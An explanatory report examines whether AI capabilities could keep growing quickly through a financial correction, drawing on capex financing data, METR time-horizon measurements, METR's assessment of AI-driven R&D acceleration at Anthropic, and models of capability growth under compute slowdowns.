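# Whether AI capabilities can keep growing fast through a financial correction

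## The question and how money becomes AI capability

Building and running the most capable AI models takes enormous computing power, and a few large companies, their shareholders and their lenders pay for it. If those investors lose money and pull back, AI progress might slow, though many people think it would slow only a little or not at all. After technology shares fell in November 2026, Croucher (2026) wrote in Newsweek, in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, "What is bad for AI's investors is not necessarily bad for AI."

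The claim is clearly at least partly right, since trained models and researchers' knowledge remain after share prices fall. But "not necessarily bad" could mean anything from no effect to several lost years. Testing the claim requires working out how money becomes capability, how far funding might fall, and exactly what people expect to continue.

### From share prices to models

Share prices affect the cost of capital, which in turn affects capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets (here mainly chips, data centres and power supply). This spending adds computing power, which companies use partly to produce new models. Each step takes time, and at each step money can come in from elsewhere or leave.

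The cost of capital is the return a company must offer its funders. A company can sell new shares, but if the price has halved, it must issue twice as many to raise the same sum. It can borrow, but lenders tend to ask for a higher rate when the share price falls, because the price is a running estimate of how much value backs the debt. Or it can spend what its existing business earns, which the share price barely affects; Meta's advertisers, for example, don't pay less when its shares fall.

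Much of the early AI spending came out of earnings, as the economist Jared Bernstein points out in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman 2026). By June 2025 the very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) were putting a record 60 per cent of their operating cash flow into capital expenditure, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Croucher cites a European Central Bank finding that capital expenditure at most American hyperscalers exceeded operating cash flow in 2026, making their free cash flow negative. They borrow to cover the shortfall, which makes their spending sensitive to market sentiment. Rebecca Patterson, a macroeconomic researcher, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Boom or Bubble?* that heavier borrowing and doubts about revenue are "pushing up the cost of debt for many AI-related firms".

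Capital can also become more expensive without a fall in share prices. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, made this case in the Financial Times in September 2026, when ten-year US government bonds yielded about 4.8 per cent. The Chinese financial journalist 张 summarises the numbers in *美债才是AI泡沫的“终极杀手”？*: AI applications earn perhaps $200 billion a year, infrastructure spending exceeds $1 trillion, and outside investors have to cover much of the difference. Sharma thinks the government would crowd many companies out of the bond market if the yield rose above 5 per cent. Labia (2026), in *When do bond yields become too high?*, uses the same threshold and warns that projects could halt above it. By late November the yield was close to 5 per cent.

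Yields above a round number like 5 per cent do not necessarily hurt shares. Yields were above that level for most of the 1990s and American shares did very well, though the US government owed far less then. Commentators disagree about what is pushing yields up. Sharma blames government deficits, whereas the introduction to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* points to the scale of AI financing. If the podcast is right, the build-out becomes more expensive to finance as it grows.

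Next, companies have to turn the money into compute, or computing power used for AI. They order chips, secure electricity and put up a building, which takes months to years from the decision to a usable machine. Some of the money adds no compute because it goes on land, grid connections or more expensive components. Suppliers also provide some extra money. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in its own customers and backed their data-centre loans, and Croucher reports that it now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about doing so.

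Companies divide their compute among training new models, running research experiments, and inference, which means running finished models for users. The training runs that produce frontier models (those at or near the best capability reached so far) cost little compared with total spending on compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, puts them at about $500 million of compute each, with $1–10 billion projected for the next generation. The five largest US hyperscalers expect to spend $800 billion or more this year. Most of what AI companies spend on compute goes to research and development as a whole, including experiments that lead nowhere.

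A company in financial trouble can protect research and serve fewer customers, or it can sell every spare chip-hour and delay research. Its total spending doesn't show which it chose. A company short of cash has good reason to favour paying customers, and if it does, its research would shrink by more than its spending. A laboratory inside a profitable parent company has more freedom to protect research.

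Finally, the model has to bring in revenue, which turns the chain into a loop. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described the loop's upward direction, in which spending produces better models, better models increase market confidence, and that confidence attracts funding for another round. It also judged that large technology companies had enough cash to make training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, but that financing would be harder beyond that. The hyperscalers ran out of free cash sooner than this might suggest, because training runs are only a small part of what they are buying.

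The wait for revenue may be the most dangerous delay, because companies commit to compute long before they know what it will earn. *The AI Bubble* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as saying in February 2026 that if revenue came a year later than forecast, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

Because of these delays, models released in the first months after a crash are built with money that companies committed before it. Their quality is therefore a poor guide to whether progress can survive a crash.

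### How far the money falls

A correction here means a fall of at least 10 per cent in a share index from its recent peak. Its effect on AI depends on which of three cases follows. If there is only a price fall, shares drop but spending plans don't change. In a spending freeze, yearly spending on AI computing stops growing, and in a spending cut it shrinks.

In a spending freeze, the compute stock (all the compute installed at a given time) would keep growing at first, because each year's purchases would still add to the chips already running. Suppose that yearly spending has gone from 1 unit to 2, then 4, then 8. (Doubling is close to the real pace, since the five largest US hyperscalers expect to spend 94 per cent more in 2026 than in 2025.) Suppose also that a unit of money always buys the same amount of compute and that chips last four years. The compute stock is then 15 units. The table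 shows the stock in each of the next four years.

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price fall only (spending keeps doubling) | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Spending freeze (8 units a year) | 22 | 28 | 32 | 32 |
| Spending cut (4 units a year) | 18 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

If spending freezes, the stock of compute still grows by almost half in the first year, then levels off as old chips retire. Even if spending halves, the stock grows for two years and doesn't fall below its later peak until the fourth. But two years into a freeze, companies have less than half the compute that the continued doubling in the top row would have given them, and after four years they have less than a seventh. The real shortfall would be smaller, because price-performance (the amount of compute that a dollar of hardware buys) improves every year and spending could not have doubled indefinitely.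 Still, the calculation shows that compute can keep growing but at a much slower rate.

Something like a fall in share prices without a fall in spending may already have happened once. In March 2026 John Higgins, chief markets economist at Capital Economics, told Fortune (2026) that the AI share bubble had already burst, judged by valuation. Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs then estimated AI capital expenditure for 2026 at $539 billion. By November the five largest hyperscalers alone expected $800 billion or more. The two figures may not cover the same companies, but spending did not fall with valuations.

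This evidence is weaker than it looks. Higgins measured share prices against earnings, and that ratio falls when profits rise as well as when prices drop. Higgins worried about the profits. A bubble in earnings would threaten the cash that insulates spending from the stock market.

### Useful, improving, or improving as fast

People who say AI will be fine after a crash may mean that existing models will stay useful, that capabilities will keep improving, or that capabilities will keep improving at the present rate. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

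Existing models would stay useful after a financial correction. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and keep running it after its maker has gone bankrupt. Jason Furman, another economist in Krugman's conversation, compares newer models to cars that do 1,000 miles an hour instead of 200. Racing drivers want the faster car, but the old one is fine for most other people. Furman uses the comparison to argue that AI companies are overvalued, but it also suggests that users would not lose much in a correction. Fewer people might be able to afford the same models, however, if prices rose. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicted that companies under financial pressure would charge more.

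Most of the historical comparisons show only that an asset can stay useful after its owner fails, not how fast the next generation of the technology will arrive. Kedrosky (2026), in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, compares AI with canals, railways, electrification and fibre optics, all of which attracted more capital than anyone could justify and caused massive losses, though the assets often proved useful in the long run. Croucher relies on the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, whose networks eventually came into use after many of their builders had failed.

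The comparison is shaky even if we consider only the assets. Cheap fibre from the dot-com bust lasted for decades, and newcomers built businesses on it. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years and wear out under heavy use. Part of that loss in value happens only because better chips keep coming, so old chips would hold their value for longer if chip development slumped, though they would still wear out.

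Capabilities can keep improving after a crash if research and the training of new models continue at any pace, but keeping the present rate of improvement requires replacing whatever growth in compute the crash takes away. Bengio and colleagues present scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that separate these outcomes. In one, progress slows, partly because investors see lower returns and scaling becomes harder. In another, it stalls, and a significant drop in AI investment is among the possible causes. The OECD considers both plausible, along with continued rapid progress and acceleration.

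### The argument, premise by premise

The full case that AI keeps improving fast through a correction needs something like these four premises:

1. Share prices are not spending.
2. Spending is not the only source of progress.
3. Software, chips and AI-assisted research keep improving without more money.
4. If today's funders retreat, others step in.

The objection to treating share prices and spending as separate is that debt ties them together. A company can ignore its share price for years if it pays for its data centres out of profits, but not if it has to return to the bond market every few months. Croucher, who thinks a correction would be healthy, says the damage goes much deeper if a valuation problem becomes a credit problem. Companies might also choose to slow their spending. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager whom Croucher quotes, thinks this would free up cash and make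 the boom last longer. That might be good for shareholders, but it would still slow the growth in compute available for improving AI.

Bengio and colleagues name compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to AI progress. The compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A 2024 estimate puts software progress, which means getting the same capability from less compute, at two- to sixfold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 10- to 30-fold annual growth in effective compute. If physical compute stopped growing but software progress continued at the same rate, effective compute would still grow two- to sixfold a year.

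Because these rates compound, they are best compared by their logarithms. Software supplies log 2 / log 10, or 30 per cent, of the growth at the low end and log 6 / log 30, or 53 per cent, at the high end. The premise is therefore correct, but roughly half to 70 per cent of the growth still comes from extra hardware. Better price-performance would preserve some of that hardware growth on a flat budget. The objection is that, according to the same review, companies "may sharply reduce scaling investments" if the investments fail to generate revenue, which could limit capability and make further gains depend more heavily on algorithms.

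That calculation also assumed that software progress would continue regardless, which is the argument's weakest assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a finding that the rate of algorithmic progress appears closely tied to the level of investment. The paper itself projects that efficiency gains will keep doubling effective compute every eight months, or about 2.8-fold a year, but only if compute and data keep scaling as they have.

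Progress in AI methods may depend on compute. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute, as do the AI systems that help with the research. Some improvements may also be scale-dependent gains, whose benefit grows with the amount of compute behind them, so a laboratory with flat compute would get less out of the same idea. But scarcity might push researchers towards efficiency, and AI-assisted research might make up for lost budgets. The fact that compute and methods improved together during a boom does not show which effect would be larger once the boom ends.

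The other funders usually suggested are governments and the surviving companies. Chatham House pointed to the Pentagon, which awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and to Chinese state investment. The Week (2026) argues that capital from China's state banks does not face the redemption pressure that venture money does. But it also says that a bust that left chipmaking to fewer and more cautious companies could tighten the supply limits that China has spent years trying to get around. China's state funding would not help much if it could not buy chips.

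The outlook is better for the companies that survive. Commenters under the essay *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expect a company like Google to withstand a bust reasonably well and have its choice of its rivals' researchers and half-finished data centres. One guesses that a bust might leave models in 2031 with as little as a third of the compute in an optimistic projection, which has them using 200 to 400 times as much as models did when the comment was written. At the projected growth rate, a threefold loss amounts to about a year's growth. This is one commenter's rough estimate, but it illustrates what a mild outcome might look like. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, also expects dominant firms to absorb their rivals, but considers this a danger that regulators should prevent.

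It isn't obvious that either group would replace the growth in spending, though. A buyer who takes over a bankrupt company's data centre keeps existing compute in use, but maintaining the present rate of growth would take new purchases on the scale of the hyperscalers' $800 billion, and that amount would have to keep rising.

### Who expects what

In *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* (2026), Reed Albergotti, who covers technology for the news site Semafor, acknowledges the growing fear that debt will burst the bubble but argues that money will not be what finally derails AI. Sharma, by contrast, expects a bust. In an October 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 published in translation as *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), Sharma finds the signs of a classic bubble: investors have overpaid for AI shares and own too many of them, and companies have overbuilt and overborrowed.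 Sharma thinks rising bond yields will probably set off the bust. It will wipe out many of some 70,000 AI start-ups, in Sharma's view, but the few survivors will carry the technology forward.

Albergotti and Sharma could therefore both be right that AI will survive its financing troubles and still disagree about the next few years. Sharma thinks that AI companies could not sustain their expansion once credit tightened, and that the full productivity gains may take decades. That view is consistent with capabilities continuing to improve, but hard to reconcile with improvement at the present rate unless better software fully makes up for the slower expansion.

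Chatham House argued in December 2025 that weak AI capability would cause a crash, rather than the reverse. It said large language models were hitting a "performance plateau", with ever smaller gains for ever higher training costs, and that investors would lose faith as a result. No plateau followed. Two months later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and capabilities kept climbing through 2026. Chatham House also argued that AI companies had no clear route to profit, and that argument does not depend on a plateau.

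*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* goes further and treats a bubble as proof that language models are not a quick path to human-level AI. Yet it also accepts that AI could be completely transformational while the companies fail to capture the value, for instance because cheap open-weight models hold prices down. Krugman recalls that this is roughly what happened to the companies that spent heavily in the dot-com years. A crash would be evidence against AI progress if investors sold because new models had disappointed them. If they sold because government bonds paid 5 per cent, the crash would be almost no evidence about the models, and its effect on capability would depend on how much computing power companies stopped buying.

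## How fast capabilities are growing and how much of the research AI does

How much a loss of computing power would slow AI depends on what is driving its progress now. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of that progress. By this measure, AI is now improving almost twice as fast as it did from 2019 to 2025. Growth in new computing capacity did not speed up, so something else must explain the change. A financial correction would weaken some of the possible causes much more than others.

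### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure at METR, first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of software and machine-learning tasks. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. In this curve, the chance that a model completes a task is

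P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

METR initially gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, the opening example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This means the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model itself may finish such a task much sooner, and it may also fail at something a person does in ten minutes.

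METR estimates the growth rate by plotting the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fitting a trend. Its original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks and found faster growth in recent years. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

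| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Models since 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7-fold |
| Models since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The November rate is far above the long-run rate but no faster than the rate METR found in January for models since 2024. METR changed the tasks in between, so this doesn't show that progress slowed. Still, the time horizons show no clear sign of a further speed-up during 2026. This is some evidence against attributing the whole increase over the long-run rate to AI research assistants that became good only recently.

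### Whether the speed-up is real

The research group Epoch AI ran a more formal test in April 2026. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures: METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index that combines many benchmarks, an index built from mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, which means constant progress, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Another used two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and one for all other models.

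A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured the error on later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. In its main test, it forecast six months ahead.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and the pair of straight lines gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect.

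Whether capabilities can keep growing fast through a correction depends partly on the shape of the curve. A pair of straight lines suggests that a change of method in 2024 raised progress to a new steady rate, whereas a hyperbola suggests that progress feeds on itself. Epoch AI could not rule out an accelerating curve, because several did well on individual measures. It also warned that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

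### Problems with measuring AI in hours

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without METR's assumption that human completion times are known exactly. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

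The evidence is thinnest for long tasks. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take. The resulting estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026).

In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low and expected more than 100 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is close to the January guess, but it comes from harder tasks, so it may not be a fair test of either forecast. Cotra had doubted that METR could build new tasks of the old kind that were long enough. Cotra also doubts that time horizons are meaningful for very long tasks, since a project that takes months is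 often made up of shorter jobs.

Increases in time horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The early versions of GPT-4, from 2023, had horizons of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had reached an hour by early 2025, so part of the growth in those years was across the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. The later rise from an hour to 27 hours was above that range, so it can't be explained the same way.

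Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such measures. He argues that showing AI is speeding up requires a scale on which each extra point is the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and that no such scale exists for AI. This is a good reason not to treat "twice as fast" as a fact about intelligence. It matters less for judging a correction's effect, where the question would be whether growth on the same scale fell after spending did. Even then, a slowdown caused by a stretch of harder tasks could look like the effect of a crash.

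The most practically important objection is that the test tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises their lack of realism, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation for 1 September is that AI can complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80 per cent reliability. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's actual figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the actual figures about 12 and 9 minutes. The task length in OpenAI's internal data also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

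Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's tests. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50 per cent reliability, and a model's horizon at 80 per cent is always shorter. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large for these two factors to explain, and it suggests that AI companies get much less help from their models than the time horizons imply.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to a research leader's daily work than coding problems are.

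### Explanations that would run out

AI capabilities in programming and mathematics have started improving faster without a matching speed-up in the growth of new computing capacity, so the two rates can differ. But computing power still grew several-fold a year throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how fast AI would improve if that growth stopped. That depends on what caused the speed-up in capabilities.

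One possible explanation for the faster growth is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer, which is where Epoch AI found the speed-up. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes the jump from about threefold to tenfold growth a year to companies putting more of their compute into this kind of training. If so, the effect should fade, because that share cannot exceed 100 per cent. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1 per cent of its training compute to 50 per cent has multiplied it by 50 without buying a chip, but it can then only double it the same way before it needs more compute.

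The essay predicted the slowdown for 2026 or 2027. It had not arrived by November, when METR's figure was still equivalent to tenfold growth a year. There is also earlier evidence that reinforcement learning does not explain all of the growth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) noted that companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning without causing any very large jumps. The doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024.

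Models also do more inference per task, writing out more steps and making more attempts. Epoch AI can't separate the effect of this from that of reinforcement learning, because both grew over the same few months, along with the use of written-out reasoning. The difference would matter in a spending cut, because a company pays for training once but pays for long chains of reasoning every time someone uses the model. If compute became scarce, the company might have to ration them, and users could get less capability from the same model.

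A third possibility is that the leading developers gave a larger share of their compute to training, or bought a larger share of the world's chips. Either way, a developer's compute for training could grow faster even if growth in the world's supply did not speed up. The developers had the money to do this. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026.

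*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent speed-up at the company. The compute that Anthropic's researchers use for experiments and AI assistants could still be a cause.

Companies could keep shifting compute from one use to another during a spending freeze, because doing so costs no extra money. They can't do this for long, because no use can take more than 100% of the compute. AI's help with the research itself has no such obvious limit, and people who expect progress to survive a crash rely most on this explanation for capability growth.

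### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted some fifteen interviews with employees and studied the company's internal figures for staff numbers, AI use, benchmark scores and the compute that went into training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

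The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

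Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If neither explanation is right, Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals.

The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out a single jump with no other change in the rate, which one could argue for from public models alone. That jump would have come when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of model larger than its Opus line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's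 Shortform*, finds that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the same chart quite well. A jump from building a larger model takes money, and Anthropic can't repeat it every few months.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this highly uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the guess is right and the effects are additive, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, and without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times that pace.

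Outsiders can't check how METR reached that guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up in the coming year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. This is the most important omission for judging the effect of a financial correction, because if chips for experiments are the next thing to run short, a spending freeze would slow AI research much sooner than one would expect from the public figures.

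Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

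These measurements are at least better than previous surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

### Which parts of research AI can do

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

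AI helps much more with some research tasks than with others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours, and a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled why AI can greatly increase the amount of code written without increasing research output by as much. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, AI makes it instant, and the other half takes as long as before, the researcher can finish at most twice as many projects, however much code the AI writes. Any code beyond what those projects need goes into ideas that were not worth trying before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

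Research taste, or knowing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, is the harder part to automate. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of it, experiment design, on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested chooses the experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code. A run ends after 40 hours on an H100 (an Nvidia AI chip) or 120 hours of real time. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline.

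The score measures taste by compute efficiency, so a researcher who reaches the expert's result with half the experimental compute scores twice as high as the expert. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

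This experiment is the most relevant to a correction because it directly measures how much more AI can get out of a fixed supply of chips. If the result is taken at face value, a laboratory that bought no new chips could get as much from its experiments as if it had more than twice as many.

But TasteVal also found no break in trend when it judged models by the quality of their final answers. By that measure, performance kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both findings can be true if results improve quickly at first and then level off, because a slightly better researcher can then reach the expert's level much sooner and still finish only a little higher. AI may therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to reach known standards without finding much better methods.

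TasteVal also gives the models their problems, and AI is weaker at choosing problems than at working on them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which models wrote from the literature available in 2025, with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

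### Do AI researchers replace money or consume it?

Using AI to do research doesn't require a salary, but it takes the same scarce compute as everything else. The amount used is growing extremely fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users' usage is worth up to $23,000 a day. At that rate, a single researcher's usage would be worth almost $6 million over 250 working days, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list price.

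A second data set shows similar growth. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, which means output doubled about every five weeks. Growth near that rate can't last, whatever happens to share prices, because doubling every month would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year.

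Agents are good value if they save more compute than they use. Rising use doesn't prove that they are poor value, because researchers who pay nothing for their agents will use them for trivial jobs as well as important ones, and a company short of compute could drop the trivial jobs first and lose little. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed supply of research compute and AI makes its experiments 2.3 times as efficient, as in TasteVal. If agents use 10 per cent of the supply, the remaining 90 per cent supports as much research as 207 per cent of the supply would without AI. If they use half, the equivalent figure is 115 per cent. The gain disappears when agents use 57 per cent, or only 13 per cent if the true efficiency is at the bottom of TasteVal's confidence interval.

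This simple sum undervalues agents because it leaves out the human time they save. It also leaves out the extra experiments they generate. OpenAI's researchers used their agents to run more experiments, rather than the same number on fewer chips. That is sensible during a boom, but it means nobody has yet seen how much AI-assisted research slows down when new chips stop arriving.

Without any growth in hardware, Anthropic could improve its models at roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times its pace before the speed-up, at most. That would be 25 to 37 per cent slower than its current pace of 1.9 times. This upper limit assumes that software supplied 30 to 53 per cent of progress before October 2025, as the estimates in Bengio and colleagues' review imply, that growth in hardware supplied the rest, and that the whole speed-up came from better software.

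With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, the same calculation gives 0.7 to 0.9, slower than the old pace. Both results also assume that AI researchers would achieve as much with a fixed supply of chips as with a growing one, which is hard to believe of a laboratory where agent use has been doubling every month.

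## Models of capability growth when computing power grows more slowly

The calculation for Anthropic treated software and hardware as separate sources of progress, so software could keep improving at the same pace after hardware growth stopped. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that researchers need ever more compute to keep improving software. In its model, halving the growth in compute also halves the growth in time horizons. In some models where AI does much of the research, a loss of compute slows progress far less.

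### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations. The first links an AI model's time horizon to its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used in training, and A is the gain from software progress. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how the software improves:

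dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments speed up research, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. (This β is unrelated to the one in METR's success curve.) The economist Charles Jones used the same form in 1995 to explain economic growth, but with the number of researchers in place of E.

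Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of software, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise it and past progress lowers it, because the easier ideas have gone. If E grows at a steady rate, software growth settles where these two effects cancel:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

In this model, software improves at a steady rate only because researchers keep getting more compute. With a fixed supply, they would still find improvements, but more and more slowly.

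The growth of the time horizon depends on both kinds of compute:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. If companies keep dividing their research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and the formula becomes

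growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, based on earlier work on OpenAI. Combining these gives 0.89, so horizons should grow a little more slowly than compute.

The two growth rates are proportional only if ε stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which could not have happened in their model if ε had been changing. A constant ε also means F is a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

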